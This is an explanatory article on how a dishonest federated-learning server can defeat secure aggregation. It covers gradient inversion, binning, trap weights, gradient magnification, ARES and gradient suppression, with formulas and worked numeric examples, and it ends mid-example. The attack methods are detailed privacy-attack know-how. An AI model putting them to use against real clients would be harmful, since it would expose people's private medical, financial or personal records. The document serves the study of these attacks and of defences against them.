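# How a dishonest server can isolate and track one client's data in federated learning

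## Federated learning and secure aggregation up to 2020

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, each participating device or institution (a client) trains it briefly on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new model. The name comes from a group at Google. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for phones, which hold text and photographs that are good training material but often too private to collect. Hospitals and banks have since adopted it. A round on phones typically involves hundreds or thousands of clients, and a round among institutions involves five to ten, according to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of privacy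 attacks and defences.

The client keeps its raw data and sends the server only an update, but the update can reveal a good deal about that data. Researchers therefore added secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. From 2021 on, a series of papers showed that a dishonest server can get around this protection without breaking any cryptography, because it decides which model each client trains and whose updates go into the sum. These attacks rely on details of the training and the protocol that were already in place by 2020.

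### One training round

The model's parameters, $w$, are the numbers that training adjusts. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and the participating clients together hold $n$. The loss $F_k(w)$ measures how badly, on average, the model with parameters $w$ predicts client $k$'s examples. At the start of round $t$, the server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$.

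In the simpler of the two standard algorithms, FedSGD, each client computes one gradient, $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, and returns it. The server then takes a single step against the weighted average, with a step size $\eta$ called the learning rate:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

The second algorithm, FedAvg, gives the clients more to do between messages. Each client splits its data into batches and takes a step of its own for every batch $b$, $w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla \ell(w^k; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that batch. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes over its data takes 240 such steps. It returns the parameters it has arrived at, and the server averages them:

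$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

When each client makes one pass over its whole dataset as a single batch, FedAvg gives the same result as FedSGD. Doing more local work in each round helps because phones have slow uplinks and fewer rounds are needed. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronised gradient steps like FedSGD's.

Averaging the clients' parameters only makes sense if the clients all start from the same ones. McMahan's group trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. So an honest server has a practical reason to send every client the same model. But each client sees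 only its own copy, and neither formula gives it a way to check what the others received.

Both formulas need only a weighted sum from the clients, so the server can compute them with secure aggregation. Each client can multiply its update by $n_k$ and submit the result along with $n_k$. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the $n_k$.

### Gradients and inactive neurons

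A gradient is the list of a function's partial derivatives. For a neural network, it has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed.

Some of these entries can be exactly zero, and the reason lies in how a typical neuron works. It computes $z = \theta \cdot x + b$ from its input $x$, using adjustable weights $\theta$ and an adjustable offset $b$, the bias. It then passes $z$ through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for the neuron's output and $L$ for the loss, the chain rule gives

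$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}'(z) \cdot x$$

The middle factor is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative (software normally uses 0 when $z = 0$ too). With weights $(1, -2)$, bias $-1$ and input $(1, 1)$, $z = -2$ and the neuron outputs 0. Raising the first weight to 1.01 changes $z$ to $-1.99$, but the output is still 0, so the loss does not change. The neuron is inactive on this example, and its weights and bias receive a zero gradient whatever the label or loss function.

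A client's gradient is an average over a batch of examples. The entries for a ReLU neuron are all zero if the neuron is inactive on every example in the batch, but a single example that activates it usually makes some of them non-zero. Neurons sometimes become permanently inactive during ordinary training, which is known as the dying-ReLU problem. In a sum over clients, a client whose entry is zero contributes nothing at that position. Under FedAvg, the client returns a parameter unchanged if that parameter's gradient stays at zero.

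### What a single update gives away

McMahan and colleagues already pointed out in 2016 that a gradient can leak a client's data. If a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the phone's owner has typed. McMahan's group thought it would be harder to extract data from the sum of many gradients of a dense network, but did not consider this safe.

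Three years later Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, recovered whole training examples. The technique, gradient inversion, means reconstructing training data from an update. Their attacker knows the model $W$ and one client's gradient $\nabla W$. It starts from a random dummy input $x'$ and dummy label $y'$, computes the gradient these would produce, and adjusts them until the two gradients match:

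$$x'^*, y'^* = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell(F(x', W), y')}{\partial W} - \nabla W \right\rVert^2$$

Here $F(x', W)$ is the model's prediction for the dummy input. On four image datasets, including one of faces, the reconstructed images were almost identical to the originals. Against a language model, the attack turned random words into nearly the exact training sentence within about 30 iterations.

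The conditions favoured the attacker, as the networks had untrained random weights. Because the method needs second derivatives, Zhu and colleagues also replaced ReLU with a smooth function and removed some downsampling from the image network. Larger batches took more iterations. Later work relaxed many of these restrictions. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that under the usual training loss for classification, an attacker can read the label from the gradient with certainty. For a single example, the derivative of that loss with respect to a class's score equals the predicted probability of the class, minus 1 if the class is the true one, so only the true class has a negative derivative. Other researchers then extended inversion to standard image networks, more realistic batch sizes and several local steps of FedAvg.

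Adding noise to the update helps protect the client's data but can make the model less accurate. When Zhu and colleagues added enough Gaussian noise to stop their attack, accuracy on a 100-class image task fell from 76.3% to 45.3%. Setting more than a fifth of the gradient's entries to zero also stopped the attack, at least in the form they tested.

An attacker may only want to know whether a client's training data contains a given record, rather than reconstruct the data. This is called membership inference. If a medical model is trained on patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was used reveals that they have the disease. Before 2019, researchers had trained classifiers to decide from a participant's gradients whether a particular record was in the batch.

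Studies often report the accuracy of such attacks on an equal mix of members and non-members, but this average can hide a few people whose membership is easy to detect. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members. For example, if an attack flags one in a hundred members and one in a thousand non-members, it misses 99% of the members, but on an equal mix about ten of the people it flags are members for every one who is not.

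### Adding up masked updates

All these attacks start from one client's update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Most later work builds on the protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017). Clients first clip, scale and round their updates to whole numbers, and all arithmetic is then done modulo a number $R$ larger than any possible total. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a pairwise mask, which one client adds to its input and the other subtracts.

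In an example with three clients, A, B and C have inputs 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. A and B share the mask 31, A and C share 58, and B and C share 12.

| Client | Input | Adds | Subtracts | Sends (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 31 and 58 | nothing | 93 |
| B | 7 | 12 | 31 | 88 |
| C | 2 | nothing | 58 and 12 | 32 |

The server adds 93, 88 and 32, gets 213, and keeps the remainder 13. This equals 4 + 7 + 2 because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server can learn nothing else from the three messages. If the inputs had been 5, 6 and 2 and the mask for AB had been 30, the clients would have sent the same numbers. For any three inputs that add up to 13, there are masks that would produce these messages, and all such masks are equally likely.

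A real update has thousands or millions of entries, and each needs a mask. To avoid exchanging vectors that long, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret seed, and both expand it with a pseudorandom generator, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. They agree on the seed through Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each client publishes a public key computed from its private key. Both clients in a pair can then derive the same secret, each using its own private key and the other's public key.

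Phones often lose their connection, and then the masks don't cancel. If C disappears before sending its number, the server has 93 + 88, which is 81 modulo 100, and must subtract the masks 58 and 12 to get the correct sum of 11. Each client therefore splits its private key into shares beforehand and gives one to each of the other clients. Any $t$ shares rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. *LightSecAgg* (2021) illustrates the scheme with three clients and a threshold of two, which tolerates one dropout and one curious participant.

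This repair creates a new vulnerability. Suppose C was only slow, and its 32 arrives after the others have helped the server rebuild C's masks. The server can add 58 and 12 back to get 102, which reveals C's input, 2. Bonawitz and colleagues fixed this by adding a second mask, which each client generates on its own and also splits into shares. The surviving clients release shares of a client's key if it dropped out or shares of its second mask if it reported, and an honest client never releases both for the same peer.

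A dishonest server could still tell some clients that client C had dropped out and others that it had not, and so collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, the version of the protocol for dishonest servers adds a round called "ConsistencyCheck", in which the clients sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures. They do not compare the models they received.

The added traffic was manageable. With 1,024 clients and about a million entries, each client sent 1.73 times as much data as it would have without protection. Dropouts greatly increased the server's computation, since it had to regenerate every mask that a missing client shared with a remaining one. With 500 clients and 100,000 entries, this computation took about 2 seconds if no clients dropped out and 143 seconds if 30% did.

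Each client also had to share masks with every other client, which limited the size of a round. Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, removed this limit by having each client share masks with only a small random set of neighbours, which grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. Against an honest-but-curious server, a billion clients could then take part with the same computation and communication per client as the older protocol needed for a thousand. For a stronger adversary, they considered a round of 10,000 clients in which 5% were corrupt and another 5% dropped out. Each client contacted 3% of the others, and the protocol still guaranteed that its input was added to those of at least 5,000 more.

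The sparser network weakened the guarantee slightly. A malicious server can split the clients into large groups and learn a separate total for each. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 5,000 clients, a 20% corruption rate and a 20% dropout rate, in which the server obtains two totals instead of one. *Flamingo* puts typical deployments at 50 to 5,000 clients per round, drawn from a population of 100,000 to 10 million, so a round of 5,000 is realistic.

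### Two protections in one sum

People expected the sum to protect privacy in two ways, which *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) calls "privacy by aggregation" and "privacy by shuffling". In privacy by aggregation, the contributions of hundreds of clients dilute the trace of any one record until too little remains for inversion to recover it. Privacy by shuffling means that even if the server extracts something from the sum, it cannot tell which client supplied it. Bonawitz and colleagues illustrated this with a phone keyboard, where the server may learn that somebody in the group typed a certain word, but not who.

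Dilution and anonymity can fail separately. Secure aggregation does not guarantee any particular amount of dilution. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey first published in 2019, lists among the limits of these protocols that the totals of each round "may still leak information". A formal bound on that leak requires an additional method, such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise. The masks keep a client anonymous within the group only to the extent that the recovered material does not identify its owner, as a message signed with a full name would.

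Both protections also depend on having a group of real, independent clients. If the server knows that B and C hold 7 and 2, it can subtract those values from the total of 13 to get A's 4, and no masking can prevent that.

### Which server the protocols guard against

How well these methods protect clients depends on how the server behaves. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server may send false or inconsistent messages, withhold others, or collude with some of the clients. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), which describes an early version of the masking scheme, assumed honest clients and did not cover arbitrarily malicious servers colluding with clients. The 2017 paper covers both honest-but-curious and malicious servers.

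If a malicious server colludes with some of the clients, the 2017 protocol needs a threshold $t$ above two thirds of all clients. With 1,000 clients, the smallest such threshold is 667. The server may then control up to 333 clients, and any total it learns still includes the inputs of at least 334 honest clients.

Counting clients gives no protection if the server can invent them. Phones have no direct connection to one another, so every message between them, including the public keys, passes through the server. A malicious server could generate two public keys and give them to A as those of B and C. A would then share its masks with two Sybil clients, which are fake participants that the server controls. The server would know both masks, 31 and 58, and could subtract them from 93 to get A's value, 4. In the full protocol, it would also receive all the shares of A's private mask, so that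 mask would not protect A either.

This is why the protocol needs a public-key infrastructure, a trusted register that ties each key to one client. Clients sign their messages and the others check the signatures against the register, so the server cannot pose as any registered client. Bonawitz and colleagues allow one alternative, which is to assume that the server behaves honestly while it distributes the first keys. They argue that, with either safeguard, a malicious server can lie only about which clients have dropped out, and the signed list of survivors protects against that.

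The substitute is demanding in practice because every round needs fresh keys, as Ma and colleagues point out, so the server would have to behave honestly at the start of each one, hundreds or thousands of times over a training run. The register stops the server from impersonating a client, but the server still chooses who takes part, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that the server could favor devices it has already compromised.

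### The input that the proofs take as given

In the 2017 security theorem, each client $i$ holds a vector $x_i$, and a malicious server acting within the stated limits learns nothing about the honest clients' vectors beyond a sum over sufficiently many of them. The proof compares the protocol with an ideal one, in which a trusted third party collects the inputs and announces only the total. In both, $x_i$ is already fixed when the protocol begins. This is a reasonable assumption for a salary survey or a count of software crashes, because the party adding the numbers does not influence them.

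In federated learning it has. The client computes its input from its data $D_i$ and from the model $w_i$ that the server has just sent it, so what the server receives is

$$\sum_i x_i = \sum_i \Delta(w_i, D_i)$$

where $\Delta$ stands for local training. An honest server sends everyone the same $w_i$. A malicious one can pick each $w_i$ as it likes, and through it influence the vector that the client then masks and submits with perfect correctness. The theorem remains true in that case, because it covers the addition and not the training that comes before it. Pasquini and colleagues turned this gap into working attacks in 2021, and their attacks succeed even if the ideal third party does the adding.

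## Isolating single records when every client gets the same model (from 2021)

*Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), a survey of gradient inversion, concludes that aggregation and larger batches can generally defeat an honest-but-curious server. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, October 2021) noted that one of the strongest attacks of this kind recovered 28% of the photographs in a batch of 48, by a charitable measure, and that the rate dropped drastically for larger batches.

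Their own attack did far better because the server chose a model suited to the attack. Several other attacks followed. In all of them, the server can send the same manipulated model to every client, so comparing the models they received would not reveal the manipulation to clients.

### Reading an input off a linear layer

The attacks exploit a property of linear layers, also called fully connected layers, in which every neuron computes its weighted sum $z$ from the whole input. By the chain rule, the gradient of a neuron's weights is the input $x$ multiplied by a single number, $\delta = \partial L/\partial z$. The gradient of its bias is $\delta$ alone. Dividing one by the other gives the input:

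$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \delta x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta, \qquad x = \frac{\partial L/\partial \theta}{\partial L/\partial b}$$

Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.7, and $\delta$ is $-0.5$. The weight gradients are $-0.1$ and $-0.35$, and the bias gradient is $-0.5$. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives exactly 0.2 and 0.7. The server needs neither the label nor the slow search that gradient inversion usually involves.

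If a second image, (0.9, 0.1), activates the same neuron with $\delta = -1.5$, the summed weight gradients are $-1.45$ and $-0.5$, and the summed bias gradient is $-2$. Division then gives (0.725, 0.25), a weighted average of the two images that matches neither. But a record that leaves the neuron inactive adds zero to both sums. If only one record in the whole round activates the neuron, division recovers that record, however many clients took part. Averaging the gradients instead of summing them doesn't change the result, because it scales both gradients by the same factor.

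Fowl and colleagues trace the observation to work from 2017. It rarely helps an attacker with an ordinary model, because many records activate each neuron. So the server has to make a neuron, or a combination of neurons, respond to only one record.

### Sorting records into bins

Fowl and colleagues let the server insert a linear layer with ReLU into the model. All neurons in this layer have the same weights, so they measure the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness. Each neuron has a different bias, which sets the brightness above which an image activates it.

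Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds define a bin of brightness values. The two images above have average brightness 0.45 and 0.5. A neuron with threshold 0.40 is active on both, and its gradients are $(-1.45, -0.5)$ for the weights and $-2$ for the bias. A neuron with threshold 0.48 is active only on the second image, and its gradients are $(-1.35, -0.15)$ and $-1.5$. Subtracting these from the first neuron's gradients cancels the contribution of every image brighter than both thresholds and leaves $(-0.1, -0.35)$ and $-0.5$. Dividing the weight difference by the bias difference gives the first image, (0.2, 0.7). This requires each image to produce the same $\delta$ at both neurons, which the server ensures by giving both neurons the same weights into the next layer.

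The server must know beforehand roughly how the measured quantity is distributed, though not the data itself, so that it can set thresholds that make all bins equally likely. For brightness, 0.1% of the ImageNet photo collection was enough to approximate the distribution closely. If the server measures a random weighted sum instead, the values are close to normally distributed for many kinds of data. Some models, including many for text and tables, already contain suitable linear layers, so the server only needs to change parameters.

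Fowl and colleagues placed 128 bins in front of a standard image network and recovered most of a batch of 64 photographs almost perfectly. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how closely two images match, was 75.75 decibels, compared with 12.93 for an earlier attack on batches of eight. An extra 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller mean squared error, and at 20 decibels the typical error is a tenth of the pixel range. PSNR has no upper limit, so a few exact copies can greatly raise the average. In a test on text, the attack used 512 bins and recovered 110 of 128 sentences word for word.

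### How much the sum protects

A record is alone in its bin if every other record lands somewhere else. With 256 equally likely bins and 64 records, the probability of this is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{256}\right)^{63} \approx 0.78$$

If 100 clients with 64 records each contribute to the sum, the exponent becomes 6,399 and the probability falls to about one in 75 billion. Each bin then holds 25 records on average, and the server gets only blends of records. To bring the probability back to 0.78, the server would need 25,600 bins, which would take about 3.9 billion weights for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

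Fowl and colleagues' own formula gives a result less favorable to the attacker, 0.64 for 64 records. It assumes that every way of dividing the records among the bins is equally likely, but records that land independently spread out more evenly.

The server can also try to extract just one record by making a single narrow bin that, on average, one record from the entire sum falls into. If records land independently, the bin holds exactly one record with a probability of about $1/e$, or 37%, however large the sum is. Fowl and colleagues used their formula to calculate a rate of one record in every four batches. They used this method to extract one photograph, of a minibus, to machine precision from a gradient averaged over 16,384 photographs. The layer needed only twice as many extra parameters as one image has values. A bigger sum reduces the share of records that leak, but a server that runs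 enough rounds still gets some.

These experiments used large batches instead of a full secure aggregation protocol. Fowl and colleagues argue that only the total number of records matters, so ten clients with 100 records each are equivalent to one client with 1,000. This is correct for a single gradient step, because the server receives the same sum in both cases.

FedAvg makes the attack harder because each local step shifts the thresholds. To compensate, Fowl and colleagues switched to an activation function that responds to changes only within one bin, and used larger weights to make the shifts matter less. When they split 64 images into eight local steps, they could still match 70% of them to their originals, about as many as with a single step.

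The server gets a record without the name of the client it came from. Fowl and colleagues say that their attack reduces secure aggregation to "secure shuffling", meaning that records are still anonymous but no longer mixed together. Even so, the content of a record can reveal whose it is. For example, the minibus in the recovered picture had a legible licence plate, which the researchers blanked out before publishing it.

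### Trap weights

An extra layer as wide as the input is easy to notice, and clients may have agreed on the architecture in advance. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, December 2021) describes an attack that changes only the weights of a linear layer already in the model. The server makes about half of each neuron's weights negative and the rest positive, balanced so that few records activate the neuron. With enough such neurons, some will be active on exactly one record in the batch. The server can then recover that record by dividing the neuron's gradients, without first subtracting a neighbour's.

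This requires a linear layer that receives the original input. Image networks usually start with convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture. The server can set these filters to pass the image through unchanged, but the ReLU after each layer sets negative values to zero. Standard preprocessing centres pixel values around zero, so the ReLU erases about half of the image.

Trap weights have done poorly in comparisons, although the researchers who ran the comparisons were promoting their own attacks. Fowl and colleagues found binning better at every batch size they tried. In *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), binning isolated 6.6 times as many records as trap weights from batches of 64, and 7.1 times as many from batches of 256. Binning has an advantage because the server deliberately spaces the thresholds, while trap weights separate records by chance.

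Summing over many clients makes it even harder to isolate a record, because a neuron must then stay inactive on every other record in the round. Shi and colleagues list a later attack by Boenisch's group that uses Sybil clients.

### Magnifying one gradient

*Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that doesn't need a linear layer at the input. The server changes only the last layer of a classifier, which computes a score for each class from the features that earlier layers extract. The attack therefore applies to almost any classifier.

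The server first picks a target class. It sets the weights of all other classes to zero and gives those classes a large bias, so the model considers every image very unlikely to belong to the target class. By the rule that *iDLG* uses to read labels, the derivative of the loss with respect to the target class's score is close to 0 on images of other classes and close to $-1$ on images of the target class. Because the other classes have zero weights, the error reaches the earlier layers only through the target class's score, so the gradient of those layers comes almost entirely from images of the target class. Wen and colleagues prove that the server can make the contribution from other images arbitrarily small.

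If several images belong to the target class, the server separates them by a single feature $f$. It sets the class's score to $\beta(f - \theta)$, with a large $\beta$, and all other scores to zero. Target-class images with $f$ above the cutoff $\theta$ are then classified correctly with high confidence and contribute almost no gradient, while those below it are confidently misclassified and contribute a large one. The server picks $\theta$ so that on average one image falls below it. If the server knows how $f$ is distributed, a single image dominates the target class's contribution with a probability of at least $1/e$, the same 37% as for one narrow bin.

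Images of other classes can interfere if their feature value exceeds the cutoff, because the model then confidently assigns them to the target class and they also produce large gradients. The server therefore needs a feature that distinguishes the target class from the rest. Wen and colleagues found that such features appear naturally in later rounds of training, so the attack may not work early on.

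The server can learn the distribution of $f$ from the clients. Dividing the last layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the average features of the target-class images. In a phone network, the server can take these measurements on some clients and attack others, so it never needs the same phone twice. Hospitals take part in every round, so the server can query them repeatedly.

After isolating a gradient, the server still has to reconstruct the image from it. Wen and colleagues use existing inversion methods for this and report high-fidelity images in both settings. When Gong and colleagues repeated the attack on a small network, the images scored only 12 to 13 decibels, but the score hardly changed between batches of 32 and 256. The method can thus pick one record out of a large batch, and the quality of the image depends on the inversion method. Secure aggregation does not prevent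 the isolation, because the clients in a group all receive the same parameters and the sum of their updates behaves like one larger batch.

### Recovering inputs from deeper layers

*ARES* (Gong et al., March 2026) uses binning under the restriction that the server may change the model's parameters but not its architecture. In an image network, the first linear layer usually comes after several convolutional layers. Binning at this layer therefore isolates a processed version of the image, from which the server must reconstruct the original.

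Normally this is impossible to do exactly. ReLU has erased some of the values, and the layer may have fewer inputs than the image has pixels. *ARES* gets around this with a technique from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs signals from few measurements. Most images are sparse in a suitable representation: a small number of wave patterns describes them well, which is also why they compress well. The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights, so that its outputs act as independent measurements of the image, and makes the other convolutional layers pass these on. It then looks for the sparsest set of wave patterns $\alpha$ that explains the recovered values $h$:

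$$\tilde{\alpha} = \arg\min_\alpha \lVert \alpha \rVert_1 + \lVert h - \mu A \alpha - \mu b \rVert_2$$

The first term favours solutions with few non-zero entries. In the second, $A$ describes how the random layer measures each pattern, $b$ is the layer's bias, and $\mu$ is a scaling factor that approximates ReLU with a straight line.

The server doesn't need a sample of the clients' data, but it has to assume that clients normalise their inputs in the standard way and that the data is sparse in a known representation. For text, Gong and colleagues derived that representation from a public model's word vectors.

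They also tested the older attacks on the same four-layer network, which has two convolutional layers followed by a linear layer of 1,024 neurons. The table gives the PSNR in decibels on ImageNet photographs. The magnification figures are for the one image that attack targets, and the others are averages over the batch.

| Attack | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning, Fowl and colleagues | 16.58 | 15.20 | 14.86 |
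| Trap weights, Boenisch and colleagues | 12.92 | 12.59 | 12.56 |
| Magnification, Wen and colleagues | 12.71 | 12.68 | 12.49 |
| *ARES*, Gong and colleagues | 104.89 | 90.72 | 41.61 |

Binning scores far lower here than the 75.75 decibels in the original paper. Fowl's team put its layer in front of the network, where it received the intact image. Gong's team kept the architecture fixed and passed the image through convolutional layers, where ReLU removed about half of the signal. Binning and *ARES* isolated almost the same share of records, so the improvement with *ARES* comes from the reconstruction.

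In networks made only of linear layers, *ARES* can separate records at the second layer that shared a bin at the first. Its formula predicts that two layers of 1,024 neurons should recover over 80% of the records in a batch of 384. Using the second layer raised the measured recovery rate by about 11% for batches of 64 and 28% for batches of 256, compared with binning at one layer.

The attack also worked with some noise added. Under differential privacy with a privacy budget of 10 (a smaller budget means more noise), the images still reached about 20 decibels. Adding more noise significantly reduced the model's accuracy.

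Gong and colleagues tested *ARES* under secure aggregation with ten clients and reached 53.7 decibels on 320 records and 51.9 on 640. But each client received a different model, following the approach that Pasquini and colleagues had introduced, so the result doesn't show how well *ARES* works when all clients get the same one. Ten clients are also a weak test of how well summing their updates protects their records. Even if they all received the same model, 1,024 equally likely bins would leave about 54% of 640 records alone in a bin.

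### Knowing that a recovered record is real

A person can usually see when a recovered photograph is a blend of two others, but in a table of ages, incomes and working hours, a blend looks as plausible as a real record. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) presents an attack that lets the server check whether it has isolated a real record.

The model must begin with a linear layer followed by ReLU, as is common for tabular data. The server may change only the model's parameters. It starts with evenly spaced thresholds, discards the empty bins between them, and divides the others more finely in the next round. Because the search adapts to the data, the server needs to know only the range of each input value in advance, not the distribution.

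In every round the server also redraws the weights of the last layer at random, which changes each record's $\delta$ and makes the check possible. Suppose the two images from before share a bin, with $\delta$ values of $-0.5$ and $-1.5$. The bin's weight gradient is then $(-1.45, -0.5)$. In the next round both values are $-1$. If the images still share a bin, its gradient is $(-1.1, -0.8)$, which is not a multiple of the old one. If a new threshold has separated them, the two bins give $(-0.2, -0.7)$ and $(-0.9, -0.1)$, and 0.5 times the first plus 1.5 times the second equals the old gradient exactly.

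In general, the server checks whether the old gradient is a weighted sum of the new ones. If it is, with probability 1 every non-empty new bin holds a single record. The proof assumes that the records in the old bin are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

Diana and colleagues tried this on a client with 2,048 census records and a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds and had confirmed them all by round 12, with no false ones. It also recovered the incomes the model was learning to predict. The group's previous attack, from 2025, needed 20 rounds even when the server knew how close the two most similar records were. After four rounds, that attack had produced about 1,000 correct records and 430 false ones, and the server had no way to tell them apart.

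All of this assumes that the client computes one gradient on its full dataset in every round. Under FedAvg, the attack recovered between 259 and 863 of 1,024 records after 30 rounds, depending on the batch size and the number of local passes. It also produced some false records.

Diana and colleagues did not test the attack under secure aggregation. The check compares the same records across rounds, which a server cannot do if it sees only sums over newly drawn groups of phones. A fixed group of hospitals that all take part in every round comes closer to allowing this comparison.

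### Withholding entries with too few contributors

Secure aggregation sets a minimum number of clients for the sum as a whole but none for its individual entries. If 500 clients take part and 499 of them have a zero in some entry, that entry of the sum is the remaining client's value. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, August 2025) proposes setting the minimum for each entry separately, so that the server learns an entry of the sum only if at least $t$ honest clients contributed a non-zero value to it.

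The protocol extends *Flamingo*, in which a small random group of users, the decryptors, helps the server remove the masks. Each client sends a list of the positions where its update is non-zero, and at those positions it adds a further mask that it shares with the decryptors. The server forwards the lists to the decryptors, who count the contributors at each position and release the combined mask only where the count reaches the threshold. All other entries look random to the server.

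If a server forged the lists to inflate a count, the decryptors would release a combined mask that includes masks the clients never added, and subtracting it would give a meaningless number. Clients that collude with the server can inflate a count more effectively, so the decryptors raise their threshold by the largest number of clients that might collude. If up to 10% of 256 clients may collude, ensuring at least 10 honest contributors requires a threshold of $25 + 10 = 35$. The guarantee also requires that fewer than a third of the decryptors collude or drop out.

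Suimon and colleagues measured the overhead with 256 clients, 40 decryptors and updates of five million entries, a tenth of which carried the extra mask. Compared with plain *Flamingo*, each round took 1.6 seconds longer for a user who served as both client and decryptor, and 6 seconds longer for the server. Traffic rose by 21% for users and 7% for the server. When 40% of the entries carried the mask, users did up to 6.4 times as much computation as in *Flamingo*, and the server up to 2.9 times as much.

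The model also loses some information, because the server cannot update entries it cannot read. In a digit-recognition task with 100 clients, final accuracy changed by at most 0.01 when every client had examples of all ten digits. When each client had only two digits, fewer clients contributed to the same entries, and accuracy fell by up to 0.05 at thresholds of 20 and 30.

Suimon and colleagues did not test their protocol against any attack, and its effectiveness should depend on which attack is used. It should work well against trap weights, since an isolated record leaves entries with only one contributor. Binning is harder to stop. In Fowl's original version, a neuron with a threshold in the middle of the range is active on every record above it, and these usually come from many clients. The decryptors would release its entries and those of its neighbour, and the difference between them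 could still belong to one record. *ARES* and *No More Guessing* rely on the same subtraction. Clients in the protocol set small entries to zero, about 95% of entries in the tests, which might spoil the subtraction, but Suimon and colleagues did not examine this.

Magnification leaves other clients' gradients small but not exactly zero, so the protection depends on their being rounded down to zero. To reduce overhead, Suimon and colleagues apply the extra mask only to selected linear layers. They say that protecting a standard image network against Wen's attack requires masking only 4.4% of it, reasoning that the attack observes only the output layer. The server does manipulate that layer, but Wen and colleagues isolate and invert the gradient of the layers before it. Protecting those layers would mean masking most of the model, well beyond the 40% that Suimon and colleagues tested.

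The lists also weaken privacy, because they reveal to the server and the decryptors which entries of each client's update are non-zero. Suimon and colleagues acknowledge that a server could infer sensitive properties of a client's data from this, and leave the problem to future work.

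## Silencing every client but one (2021–2022)

When every client gets the same manipulated model, the server has to pick one record out of everything the group contributes, which gets harder as the group grows. In November 2021, Pasquini and colleagues published an attack that avoids this problem by making every client but one contribute nothing. The server sends its normal model to the target client and a disabled model to everyone else. The disabled model's gradient is zero whatever data a client trains it on, so the sum of all the updates equals the target client's update.

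They named the attack gradient suppression and presented it in 2022 at CCS, a leading computer security conference. It relies on the server sending different models to different clients in the same round, which they called model inconsistency.

### Making a gradient vanish

A ReLU neuron that is inactive on an example gets a zero gradient. In ordinary training, whether a neuron is inactive depends on the data, but a server that chooses the parameters can make it inactive on every input by setting its weights to zero and its bias to zero or less. Its pre-activation is then $z = 0 \cdot x + b \le 0$ for any $x$.

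In a plain network, where each layer feeds only the next, the server can silence every layer by zeroing only the first layer's weights, as long as no bias in the network is positive. The first layer then outputs only zeros, so the next layer does too, and so on down the network. In many modern image networks, a normalisation layer before each ReLU turns a value $\hat{x}$ into $\gamma \hat{x} + \beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trainable. If the server sets both to zero, the ReLU outputs only zeros.

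In networks without ReLU, the server has to change the last two layers. The last layer computes its scores from $\theta a + b$, where $a$ is the output of the layer before it. With $\theta = 0$, the earlier layers don't affect the scores, so the model produces the same scores for every input and the parameters of those layers all get a zero gradient. The gradient of $\theta$ is a multiple of $a$, so the server makes it zero too by choosing parameters for the second-to-last layer that give $a = 0$.

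Those scores still depend on the last layer's bias $b$, so the bias keeps a non-zero gradient at every client. For these entries, the server receives a mixture of all the clients' values and cannot recover the target's. In ResNet50, a standard image network with 1,000 classes, this affects only 1,000 of roughly 25.6 million parameters, or 0.004%. (Pasquini and colleagues give $4 \cdot 10^{-5}$%, which seems to be the fraction with a percent sign added.) The server can pick an architecture without this bias or ignore the missing entries when it inverts the gradient. Pasquini's group ignored them and found that the inversion worked just as well.

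### The masks still cancel

In the earlier example, A, B and C held the inputs 4, 7 and 2. Suppose the server targets A and sends B and C the disabled model. The masks are the same as before.

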